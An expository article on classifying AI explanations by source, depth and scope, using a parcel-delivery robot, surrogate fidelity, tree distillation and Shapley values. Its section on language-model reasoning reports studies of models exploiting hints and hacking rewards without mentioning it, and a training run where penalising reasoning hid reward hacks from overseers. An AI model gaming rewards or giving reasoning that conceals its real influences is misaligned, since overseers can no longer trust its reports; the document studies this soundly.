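# Classifying the explanations of AI agents by source, depth and scope

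## What are source, depth and scope, and why classify explanations by them?

Source, depth and scope are three dimensions for sorting the explanations that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can give of its decisions. Raymond Sheh and Isaac Monteath proposed them in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2018). Source is where the information in an explanation comes from. Depth is how far back the explanation goes, and scope is whether it concerns particular decisions or behaviour in general. The scheme belongs to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to build systems that can explain their actions to people.

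Suppose a robot that delivers parcels in an office building can reach its destination by a short corridor (S) or a longer route (L). Before setting off, it counts the people in the corridor and reads its battery level, then follows one rule: take L if there are at least 6 people in the corridor and the battery is at least 30% full, otherwise take S. Today it counted 8 people, had 70% battery and took L. Someone waiting for a parcel asks why it took L.

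"The corridor was crowded" is a true answer. "8 people is at least 6, and 70% is at least 30%" is also true, and it adds the thresholds, so the listener can check the step from inputs to route. An engineer might want to know where the 6 came from. The answer could be that the developers fitted the rule to records of earlier trips, in which the corridor was slower than the detour once six or more people stood in it, and the detour sometimes drained a battery that had started below 30%. A building manager planning for a busy week would find the rule itself more useful, because it also covers future trips. A colleague who has only watched the robot go by could say "it seems to avoid crowds", which is true, though limited, and requires no knowledge of the rule.

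These answers are compatible but not interchangeable. People expect a similar mixture of explanations from robots. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) sorts explanations into kinds that include a user's request ("Because the user asked for recommendations"), a recurring event such as a regular meal time, and the robot's programming ("Because it's been programmed to separate lights and darks"). The robot receives a request on the day it acts, whereas its programming is part of how somebody made it.

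### Terms and definitions

The robot is an agent, a system that observes a situation and chooses actions. Its rule is its policy. The number of people and the battery level are attributes, the inputs on which a decision can depend. Much of the machine-learning literature calls them features. Training fits a system to data, and the model is what training produces. Here, training set the two thresholds from the trip records. For this robot, the model and the policy are the same rule, which joins the two thresholds with an "and". In other agents they are separate. For example, a model might predict how long each route will take, and the policy would then pick the quicker one.

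Sheh and Monteath classify the source of an explanation on a continuum from introspection to post-hoc rationalisation. An explanation is introspective if its information comes from the process that produced the decision and keeps the meaning it had there. It is a post-hoc rationalisation if the information comes from another system or module, or from an observer who treats the agent as a black box and knows no more than any other observer could. Explanations between these poles are partly introspective.

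Depth separates attribute explanations from model explanations. An attribute explanation takes the trained model as given and explains how the inputs led to the decision. It may only identify the attributes that mattered ("people and battery"), which is attribute identity, or it may also show how they determined the outcome, which is attribute use. A model explanation also explains how training data or background knowledge produced the model. Reciting the robot's thresholds counts as an attribute explanation, even though it describes the model, because it does not explain where the thresholds came from.

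Scope divides explanations into justifications, which concern a specific decision or group of decisions, and teaching explanations, which have a wider aim. Calling an explanation a justification does not imply that the decision was right. If the 8 people were all standing clear of the robot's path, the detour wasted time, but the account of why the robot took it is still a justification.

Even Sheh and Monteath, who invented the labels, mix them up in a passage on legal and forensic uses. They write of a "Scope of Model" and a "Depth of Justification", which reverses their definitions from a page or two earlier.

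The three dimensions have two values each, which gives eight combinations, and the robot can illustrate all of them. In the introspective rows, the answer comes from the robot's rule and, at model depth, also from a record of how training set that rule. In the post-hoc rows, the answer comes from a separate module that has observed the robot's trips but has no access to the rule. At model depth, this module can also search the training records.

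| Source | Depth | Scope | Answer to "why the long way?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspective | Attribute | Justification | "8 people is at least 6 and 70% is at least 30%, so the rule gave L." |
| Introspective | Attribute | Teaching | "The rule gives L whenever there are at least 6 people and at least 30% battery, and S otherwise." |
| Introspective | Model | Justification | "Today's 8 people passed the threshold of 6, which training set there because recorded trips through fuller corridors were slow. The battery passed its threshold too." |
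| Introspective | Model | Teaching | "Both thresholds come from trips in this building. In a building with wider corridors the rule would still give L at 6 people, perhaps needlessly." |
| Post-hoc | Attribute | Justification | "The corridor was crowded today, and the robot has usually gone round a crowd." |
| Post-hoc | Attribute | Teaching | "Judging by its past trips, the robot tends to go round crowds." |
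| Post-hoc | Model | Justification | "Today looks like the training trips on which the corridor was slow." |
| Post-hoc | Model | Teaching | "The training records hold many slow trips through crowds, so the robot has probably learned to avoid them." |

The post-hoc answers all leave out the battery, though none of them is false. With 8 people in the corridor and the battery at 20%, the robot will take S, and anyone who relies on "it tends to go round crowds" will predict the wrong route.

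An explanation can combine a post-hoc source with model depth, even though this seems to require an outsider with inside knowledge. Sheh and Monteath defend the combination with an example much like this one. A service robot, asked why it went the long way around the building, answers, "Because Fred told me to go that way last week." The answer has model depth because it refers to something the robot learned, yet a module could construct it afterwards from all the data available to the robot, including past experience.

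Explanations from actual research systems fit the table less neatly. *Explainable navigation under uncertainty* (2021) describes a navigating agent that can answer "Why did you not follow the hallway?" after going through a classroom instead. It answers that it would have followed the hallway if it had put the chance of the classroom leading to the goal at 10%, not 90%, and the chance of the hallway doing so at 95%, not 75%. The source is introspective because the agent acted on these beliefs. The depth is attribute because the answer gives the agent's estimates but not how training produced them. An engineer repairing the agent would want to know that next, since the 90% turned out to be far too high. Scope is harder to settle. The question is about one choice, but Sheh and Monteath count "how far would this attribute have to move to change the decision?" among the questions that call for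 teaching, and the agent's answer has that form.

### What the classification is for

Sheh and Monteath wanted a vocabulary for explanation that would be useful in requirements analysis, the stage of engineering at which people work out what a system has to do before they decide how to build it. Applications differ in what they need explained, and machine-learning techniques differ in what explanatory information they can supply. A shared set of categories lets a developer compare the two and weigh explanation against efficiency, predictive accuracy and the flexibility of the model. The person waiting for a parcel can accept "it was crowded" as an explanation. An investigator finding out why the robot blocked a fire exit needs the actual rule and probably the trip records, and if the developers chose a technique that cannot yield them, rewording the explanation afterwards will not supply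 them.

Infinitely many explanations fit any given decision, as Sheh and Monteath observe, just as infinitely many functions pass through one data point. Today's trip is consistent with the robot's real rule, but also with "always take L", "take L if the battery is above 50%" and "take L if there are at least 5 people". If the robot takes route S tomorrow with 2 people in the corridor and a 70% battery, that rules out the first two alternatives. The third will still fit until the robot meets exactly 5 people or has a low battery in a crowd. More trips can rule out more alternatives, but they don't guarantee that only the real rule remains. An explanation can therefore match everything anyone has seen the robot do and still not be the robot's reason, so someone specifying a system has to decide whether that matters for its intended use.

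A common vocabulary also prevents some misunderstandings. Researchers had been disputing whether neural networks are explainable at all, and Sheh and Monteath attribute much of the disagreement to the two sides expecting different types of explanation. A neural network can supply a list of the inputs that mattered, which is enough if that is all someone expects. It is not enough for someone who wants to know how the network used those inputs, or what in its training led it to use them.

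Sheh and Monteath leave presentation to other work. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg had argued in 2017 that explanations should suit their audience, which is often neither the AI practitioner nor the software engineer. Sheh and Monteath accept this for the wording shown to end users, but reply that practitioners, engineers and domain experts place greater demands on where the information comes from. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), on robots that choose actions from explicit beliefs, goals and plans, deals with questions outside their scheme. It recommends that home assistant robots explain surprising actions and mention the key beliefs and intentions behind them. To detect a surprise, the robot checks whether the action it has just taken belongs to a set stored for the action that comes next. If not, it gives an explanation and adds the action to the set. These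 rules determine when the robot explains itself and what it includes, but they assume it has beliefs and intentions to report. Sheh and Monteath ask whether a given technique provides such things.

### History of the article

The scheme grew out of work on robots. *Why did you do that?* (Sheh, 2017), a paper for a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), reviews techniques for generating the knowledge that explanations need, from early expert systems, which use rules taken from human specialists, to behavioural cloning, in which a system learns by imitating recorded behaviour. Sheh considers decision trees, which reach a decision through a chain of simple tests, particularly well suited to the job, and illustrates them with a robot learning to drive over rough terrain, both in simulation and in reality. The paper also discusses explanations that go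 beyond the tree's structure and draw on how the training data came about. This is close to what the later article calls model depth.

*Different XAI for different HRI* (Sheh, 2017), written for AAAI's Fall Symposium, offered a categorisation meant to express both what users and applications require and what techniques can do (HRI is human-robot interaction). Sheh and Monteath say their three dimensions evolved from that categorisation. The German journal *Künstliche Intelligenz* published their six-page article in 2018. Sheh followed it with a conference paper in 2021, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Requirements for Safe, Intelligent Robots*, and posted the 2018 article on the preprint server arXiv on 22 February 2026. The article's remarks on what current techniques can do describe the field as it stood in 2018, but its definitions do not depend on those remarks.

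The problem Sheh and Monteath addressed remains. *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (2024), a literature survey, counts 33 papers proposing practices for requirements analysis. Only 5 of them, including Sheh and Monteath's, concern explainability needs. In April 2026, *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability Synthesizing Insights from Daimler Truck* found that current requirements engineering practices still give limited support for dealing with explainability systematically.

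### Explanation and trust

Sheh and Monteath want explanations for the sake of trust, which they say requires a system to demonstrate competence, honesty and alignment. Competence is the capability to do the task. Honesty means that the process leading to the decision is transparent and accountable. Alignment means that the system has no ulterior motive and that nobody has compromised it. The list is based on a private communication from M. Freed, not on an experiment. The article calls explanations a vital part of meeting the three conditions but does not work out which kind of explanation serves which condition. We can use the robot to work out some of these connections.

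A record of punctual deliveries is good evidence of competence, but a manager can't tell from it how the robot will behave on a trip unlike any before, such as one on the first day that the building hosts a conference. A teaching explanation helps because the manager can work out from the rule that with 40 people in the corridor and 25% battery, the robot will drive straight into the crowd. Sheh and Monteath value teaching explanations in general because they help people understand how a system will behave outside the examples it has already encountered.

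The honesty of an explanation depends on its source. "The corridor was crowded" sounds the same whether it comes from the rule that produced the behaviour or from a module that guesses, and Sheh and Monteath warn that end users may have no way to tell. Yet when the aim is to make a user comfortable, as with a service robot that has surprised somebody, they think it may be better to choose an explanation the user will readily accept over the true one, provided it plausibly fits the behaviour the user is likely to see. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition of honesty, because a process is not transparent to a person who has heard only a more palatable account of it.

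Both source and depth matter for alignment. If someone had secretly added a condition to the rule that sent the robot past an advertising screen on Fridays, an introspective explanation of a Friday trip would reveal it, whereas an outside observer would have to watch the right trips and notice the pattern. If someone had instead falsified the trip records, so that training set the threshold at 6 people rather than the 10 that accurate records would have produced, the rule itself would look harmless, and only a model explanation would lead anyone back to the records. Both examples assume that whoever tampered with the robot did not also alter its explanations.

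*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that adding explanations to a system can have negative as well as positive effects, depending on design choices made during requirements analysis. With the robot, a fluent answer from a module that guesses could persuade people to rely on it in the very cases where the guess is wrong, such as when the corridor is crowded and the battery is low.

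## Does the explanation come from the process that made the decision?

Sheh and Monteath call an explanation introspective only if it draws on information from the decision process and that information keeps the meaning it had there. "8 people is at least 6" is introspective because the robot's rule compares the number of people with 6, and the explanation reports that comparison. "The robot takes L on most crowded trips" is not, even if the robot has stored that statistic, because it did not use any statistic to choose.

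If introspective explanations did not have to be meaningful, any program on a deterministic computer could explain itself by printing the contents of its memory at every instruction. A neural network could print its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, the values it computes from them for a given input. Such printouts are as close to the process as an explanation can get. Sheh and Monteath call them "Execution" versions of introspective explanations and reject them for all but the most trivial problems, because people cannot understand them and they are too inefficient to use. The robot's printout would contain the 8, the 6, the 70 and the 30 among millions of other numbers, with nothing to show that they refer to people and battery.

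A readable format does not guarantee a meaningful explanation either. Suppose the robot compared the number of people in the corridor with the number on the longer route and took whichever was emptier. A decision tree usually tests one attribute at a time against a fixed threshold, so it cannot compare the two numbers directly. It needs a series of rules instead: take the longer route if there is at least 1 person in the corridor and nobody on the longer route, or at least 2 in the corridor and at most 1 on the longer route, and so on for every count. Sheh and Monteath say that such a tree breaks a simple concept into rules that are no more meaningful to a person than a network's weights. In their classification, the tree does not support introspective explanations on those attributes, even though the agent does follow the rules.

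Some explanations fall between these poles because they are partly based on the decision process. By 2018, researchers were producing these for neural networks by inspecting a network after training, or by training it to explain and decide at the same time. The explanation and the decision may then share intermediate representations, which are patterns inside the network that stand for something such as a crowd. But Sheh and Monteath point out that nothing guarantees the same operation produced both. For example, a robot's explanation module might read the people count from the same place in memory as the rule does, then generate its own account of what the count led to. The explanation would include the right count but might be wrong about how it affected the decision.

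Sheh and Monteath are slightly inconsistent about this middle ground. At one point they equate pure introspection with the "one true" explanation and class everything else as post-hoc rationalisation, which leaves no middle. The continuum is more useful, since most explanations of neural networks would otherwise fall into a single class.

### The "one true" explanation

Sheh and Monteath hold that, of the countless explanations that fit a set of decisions, only one matches the agent's actual decision process. They add the important qualification that an introspective explanation is the true one "to a particular level of abstraction".

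Suppose the robot meets 2 people while its battery is at 20%, and it takes S. Its program might check the number of people first and stop there, because having fewer than 6 is enough to choose S. Another program might check the battery first and stop there, because 20% is too low for L. The two programs choose the same route in every possible situation, but "the battery was low" is a true account of this trip only for the battery-first program, because the people-first program never read the battery. The rule itself doesn't order the tests, so at that level both conditions for L failed and either failure would have been enough for S. A compiler may also have reordered the tests when it translated the program for the processor.

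Each level has its own true explanation, and these can differ on something as basic as whether the battery mattered. Anyone who asks for the true reason therefore has to name a level. For example, an investigator who suspects a faulty battery sensor needs the program and not just the rule, because in the people-first program the sensor could not have affected this trip. Some explanations are still false at every level. "L whenever there are at least 6 people" is one of them, because with 8 people and a 20% battery, the rule, both programs and the processor all produce S.

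An explanation can leave out detail without being wrong. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) states as a general principle that any explanation simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. That is true of approximations, but the robot's rule is simpler than either program, since it omits the order of the tests, and it still gives the right route every time. It is an open question whether a large neural network also has a level, between the arithmetic and the behaviour, at which a short and exact explanation exists. If it doesn't, an introspective explanation of it has to be very long or partly inaccurate.

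Someone observing the two programs from outside could not tell them apart, however many trips the programs made. So an explanation can agree perfectly with an agent's behaviour without being introspective.

### Fidelity

An observer with no access to the rule can still fit a simpler model to the robot's behaviour and use it to predict the next trip. This is a surrogate model. The usual measure of its quality is fidelity, the probability that surrogate and agent choose the same action:

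$$F_D(g) = P_{s \sim D}\,[\,g(s) = \pi(s)\,]$$

Here π is the agent's policy, g is the surrogate, and s is a situation drawn from D, a stated distribution of situations. (Li uses the word differently, for how well an explanation reflects the real relationships in the data.)

Suppose the observer has seen 200 trips, all with the battery above 30%. The robot took L whenever the corridor held at least 6 people, so the observer infers the surrogate rule "L if at least 6 people". The surrogate matches the robot on every trip, so its fidelity is 100%. In a later month, 15% of trips have both a crowded corridor and a battery below 30%. The surrogate predicts L on those trips, but the robot takes S. They agree on all the others, so fidelity falls to 85% even though neither the robot nor the surrogate has changed.

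More trips of the same kind would not have warned the observer. After 200 trips without a disagreement, one can be 95% confident that the rate of disagreement is below about 1.5%, but only if future trips come from the same distribution as those 200. Sheh and Monteath write that probing is the only general way to find out where any post-hoc explanation departs from the agent, and by how much. Here, a single staged trip with 8 people and a 20% battery would have revealed the disagreement.

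An 85% score also needs something to compare it with. Suppose another 10% of the month's trips are crowded and have enough battery, while the remaining 75% are uncrowded.

| Trips in the month | Share | Robot | "L if at least 6 people" | "Always S" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 people | 75% | S | S | S |
| At least 6 people, battery at least 30% | 10% | L | L | S |
| At least 6 people, battery below 30% | 15% | S | L | S |
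| Fidelity | | | 85% | 90% |

"Always S" scores higher than the observer's rule, although it doesn't mention people or batteries and can't explain a detour. This is possible because fidelity counts only matching actions, so identifying the right reason doesn't by itself raise the score.

Li proves a general lower bound for such shifts. Suppose a simplified explanation is systematically wrong in some region of situations, with an average extra error of δ there, and ε₀ is the small initial difference in error between the explanation and the true model. If a fraction λ of the weight moves into that region, the explanation's extra error becomes at least λδ − ε₀. For the robot, λ is 0.15 and δ is 1. If crowded, low-battery trips were possible before but extremely rare, ε₀ is close to 0 and the bound gives the same loss of 15 percentage points, though the theorem does not show where the bad region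 is.

Experiments show the same weakness. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network on California housing data from the middle 80% of the income range and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. Fidelity, measured as the share of variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduced, was about 0.65 within the training range and 0.289 for the lowest tenth of incomes. For the highest tenth it stayed near 0.65, but the surrogate's predictions were closer to the true values than the network's were. Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate matches a model, including the model's mistakes, so it does not measure how accurate the surrogate is on the task.

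Much like the parcel robot's observer, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, watched simulated vehicles drive round five tracks and fitted decision trees to what the vehicles did, without using the driving rules. One set of rules was itself a tree with 39 endpoints, so a surrogate tree could in principle have matched it exactly. Even heavily pruned trees predicted more than 90% of actions on average. Trees fitted only to the largest track also predicted well on the other tracks, but those fitted only to the smallest did badly elsewhere. The researchers suggest that the small track offered too little variety in how vehicles were arranged. The parcel robot's 200 trips also offered too little variety, because the battery was good on all of them.

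### Fitting a decision tree to a neural network

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, wanted to check the safety of simulated drones controlled by neural networks. Five drones move about a 20-by-20 grid, exchange messages and try to capture three targets. Checking the networks directly was intractable, so Farooq and Iqbal replaced each network with a decision tree that existing software could check.

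The researchers ran the trained drones through 1,000 episodes and recorded 100,000 situations and the action the network chose in each. They described every situation by 50 attributes they had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of other drones within radio range. A standard algorithm then built the decision tree by repeatedly splitting the data at the attribute threshold that best separated the actions. On 20,000 situations held out for testing, the tree chose the same action as the network 97.9% of the time.

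With only the raw observations and no attributes, fidelity was much lower, at 78.2%. The tree's high score therefore depends on people having chosen good attributes, and an attribute such as "distance to nearest target" can predict a drone's move even if the network does not compute that distance. Fidelity also depends on the tree's size. The 97.9% tree has about 1,800 decision points, a tree with 4,200 reaches 98.3%, and a shallower one drops to 91.2%. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to deep trees because people cannot carry out the computation themselves, even though they can always extract the rules that led to an action. For audits, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the 8 to 15 decision points on the paths that lead towards a collision.

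The remaining 2.1% of disagreements occurred mostly in crowded situations, with about 68% where a drone had at least three neighbours in range and only 7% close to a possible collision. This helps explain why the collision estimates nearly matched, at 0.3% for the trees and 0.2% for the networks, while the chance of capturing all three targets differed more, at 43.8% and 48.2%. All these figures assume that the drones start at random positions across the grid. Farooq and Iqbal warn that their results do not cover drones that start in a cluster. Starting in a cluster would put more drones in the crowded situations where the trees and networks disagree most.

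A surrogate can also describe a decision in terms of inputs that the original network never received. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes an earlier method, VIPER, which fits a tree to a network's play. VIPER then lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in the positions the tree reaches, adds these records to the data and fits again, giving extra weight to positions where a bad move would do the most harm. For the video game Pong, the resulting tree had 769 nodes and won every point, as the network did. The network worked from images of the screen, but the tree received quantities such as the ball's position and velocity. An explanation such as "it moved up because the ball's velocity passed this threshold" therefore describes the tree's inputs and may not correspond to anything in the network.

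In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes also played perfectly in trials. Software that searched for failures then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not have this failure, so anyone who used the tree to explain the network would have explained a mistake the network does not make. But Bastani and colleagues meant the tree to play in place of the network, and once the tree moves the paddle, its thresholds are the actual reason for each move. The same tree can therefore give a post-hoc explanation of the network and an introspective explanation of itself.

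A surrogate that often chooses the same moves as its agent also does not necessarily play well. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a surrogate for the game MsPacman that agreed with its agent 82.9% of the time and still played badly, and one for RoadRunner that agreed only 54.7% of the time and outplayed its agent. Bastani and colleagues had earlier shown how this can happen, with an example in which one policy departs from the best policy at a single step and earns nothing, while another departs from it almost everywhere and earns almost as much as the best policy. The choice of surrogate can improve both agreement and play. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted trees and linear models to every situation an agent visited, and the trees generally did better on both.

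### Language models that state their reasons

Someone has to build a surrogate, but a language model can produce reasons when asked, and many models now write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. The model takes its own earlier text as input while it generates the rest, so the reasoning can affect the answer, which makes this kind of explanation look introspective. However, the reasoning can also leave out something that affected the answer more. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it describes what influenced the answer.

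A simple test is to change one input and, if the decision changes, check whether the explanation mentions that input. With 8 people in the corridor, the parcel robot switches from L to S when its battery level changes from 70% to 20%. The battery made the difference, so an explanation of S that mentions only people is unfaithful. Researchers test language models by asking the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

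Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so brevity did not cause the omissions. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

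Young extended the test to 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six categories. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One attributed it to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and a third presented it as stolen from the answer key. Models changed their answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size.

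How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. An explanation can therefore be fairly reliable about one kind of influence and unreliable about another, and a single average hides that difference.

Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the one Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgment. The judge alone can shift the result considerably, as a second method of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. These percentages are useful for comparing models within one experiment, but they are not fixed properties of a model.

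The final answer is often the only explanation a user reads, and it may be less complete than the reasoning. Using a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning passages acknowledged hints, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

Planted hints might make the problem look worse than it is in ordinary use, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies on standard benchmarks without them. For example, a model might give the same answer to two questions that contradict each other and argue for it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) presents a deeper objection by Parcalabescu and Frank, that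 existing tests can be understood as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. A hint test can catch reasoning that omits the hint, but it cannot establish that reasoning which mentions the hint is a record of the computation.

Checking whether an explanation comes from the process that made the decision requires looking inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. It found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out its last digit exactly, which together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That explanation is correct arithmetic and would satisfy almost any user, but it describes a different process. Claude had presumably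 learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, but it had to develop its own way of doing the sum. The tracing captured only part of the model's computation.

### Tests of model introspection

By Sheh and Monteath's definition, a post-hoc explainer knows no more than another observer could, so comparing a model with an observer can test whether the model has inside knowledge of itself. Binder, Chua, Korbak and colleagues ran this test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it used information the records did not contain. The result held for simple tasks but not for more complex ones. Predicting one's own behaviour is also easier than reporting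 the reasons for it.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether models can detect changes to their internal states. Lindsey recorded the activation pattern associated with a concept, added it while the model was doing something unrelated, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The model sometimes reported one before the concept had appeared in its writing, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, succeeded about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. Some of its reports therefore had an introspective source, though the setting was far from everyday use. A user who receives a single report still cannot tell whether that report is introspective.

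Training can also weaken the link between reasoning and behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the task) had accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

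In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the training process, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. For the classification, this means that the source of an explanation can change during training while its format stays the same. A developer who found the reasoning informative at the start of the penalised run would have been wrong to assume it was still informative at the end.

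### When a plausible explanation is enough

Post-hoc explanations can still be useful. Sheh and Monteath concede that when nobody can find out the true reason, an explanation that fits the facts may be the only one available. People may have good theories about why a company went bankrupt but never know for certain, and they often explain their own decisions without conscious access to what produced them. Li draws on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who holds that an account of events is valuable partly because it helps people act, so it needs to be plausible and useful as well as accurate. Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, accept that studying agents from outside is inherently limited, but point out that it can still help to test an agent when its inner workings are inaccessible or nobody understands them.

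The person waiting for a parcel is the best case for this view. "It usually goes round crowds" answers their question and takes almost no effort to produce, and they won't make any decision that could go wrong because the answer omits the battery threshold. Sheh and Monteath add that such an answer should plausibly fit the behaviour the user is likely to see, which amounts to requiring high fidelity over that user's distribution of situations. An answer can stop meeting this condition without anyone noticing, as happened in the month of low batteries.

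A more serious reply is that if an explainer's task is to make behaviour sound reasonable, it will do the same for mistakes. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* tested three language models as explainers for an agent working on data from the German electricity grid. The models justified objectively wrong actions 80% to 95% of the time. Each model was tested on only 20 cases, and the prompt encouraged agreement, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems. But the prompt was realistic for deployment, and an explainer that defends nearly everything doesn't help its listener spot errors.

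Sheh and Monteath consider it vital to know the source when people use explanations to correct faults, predict a critical system's behaviour, hold someone accountable or comply with the law. An engineer who hears "it avoids crowds" after the robot has driven into one will look for a fault in the people counter, even though the counter works and the robot correctly followed its rule for 20% battery. The same answer would have done no harm to the person with the parcel. A developer can reasonably offer it to that person as long as it has a label, such as "based on past trips", and the engineer can access the rule.

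## Does the explanation say which inputs mattered, or also how they were used?

"People and battery" is a true answer to why the parcel robot took the long route, and it can come straight from the robot's own rule, but nobody can predict from it what the robot will do with 7 people in the corridor. In Sheh and Monteath's terms, the answer gives attribute identity because it identifies the inputs that mattered. Attribute use also requires a humanly meaningful account of how those inputs determined the decision, which this answer lacks.

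An explanation counts as a use explanation if it can include information about decision boundaries, the places where a change of input changes the decision. With enough battery, the robot has a boundary between 5 and 6 people, and in a crowd it has another between 29% and 30% battery. An explainer can read these boundaries from the rule or find them by sampling, trying different inputs and noting where the output changes. Someone with no access to the rule could therefore give a post-hoc use explanation after staging trips with 7, 6 and 5 people.

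Some researchers count only which inputs mattered as an explanation. Montavon, Samek and Müller define an explanation as the collection of features that contributed to a decision. Sheh and Monteath quote this definition and reject it as too narrow.

### How Shapley values divide the credit

Attribution methods express attribute identity in numbers, one for each input. Many of them use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. In explanations of a model, the inputs take the place of the players and the model's output takes the place of the proceeds. SHAP, the best-known attribution tool, works this way. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give the value of input i as

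$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,\big]$$

Here N is the set of inputs, S is any group of inputs without i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known. The bracket is the change in output when i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φ is the average change in output from adding i, over all orderings of the inputs.

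A model cannot run with an input missing, so any input left out of the set S needs a substitute value. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) proposes Baseline Shapley, which takes these values from one fixed reference case. For the robot, let the baseline be 2 people and 20% battery, and count the choice L as 1 and the choice S as 0. Two inputs give four situations to evaluate. The table also includes a stricter robot, which takes L only if there are at least 8 people and the battery is at least 60% full.

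| Inputs set to today's values | Situation | Original robot | Stricter robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 people, 20% | 0 | 0 |
| People | 8 people, 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Battery | 2 people, 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 8 people, 70% | 1 | 1 |

If the number of people changes first, the output stays at 0 because the battery is still at 20%, and the change in battery then raises it to 1. If the battery changes first, the output stays at 0 until the change in the number of people raises it to 1. Each input produces the whole change in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) describes this as an equal split of a pure interaction, an effect that the inputs have only in combination.

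The stricter robot makes the same choice as the original robot in each of the four situations, so its Shapley values are also 1/2 and 1/2. But with 7 people and 70% battery, the original robot takes L and the stricter one takes S. Someone who had only the Shapley values could not predict that difference.

A different baseline can change the scores. With a baseline of 2 people and 70% battery, the battery level is the same as in the case being explained, so the number of people scores 1 and the battery scores 0. With a baseline of 7 people and 50% battery, the scores would differ between the two robots. The original robot already takes L there, so both of its scores become 0, while the stricter robot's scores stay at 1/2. But someone could choose that baseline on purpose only if they already suspected that the robots' thresholds lay on either side of it.

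Other versions average over many stand-in values. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to choose these values: drawing them at random, drawing them conditionally on other inputs, and following the causal structure of the data. Sundararajan and Najmi found that the versions of the Shapley value give very different results, and that some give a non-zero score to an input the model does not use. This could happen if the robot's log included the time of day. The corridor is usually crowded at noon, so knowing that it is noon raises the expected output, and the time of day gets a non-zero score even though the rule does not use it.

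Averaging can also hide an input that matters. Létoffé and colleagues give a model with two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1. If A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is. If A is 0, the output is −1/2 when B is 0 and 3/2 when B is 1. When both inputs are 1, A alone guarantees the output. But the average output over all four combinations is 3/4, and learning A first raises it by 1/4, to 1. Learning B first raises it to 5/4, and learning A then lowers it by 1/4. A's two changes average to 0, so A scores 0, while B scores 1/4.

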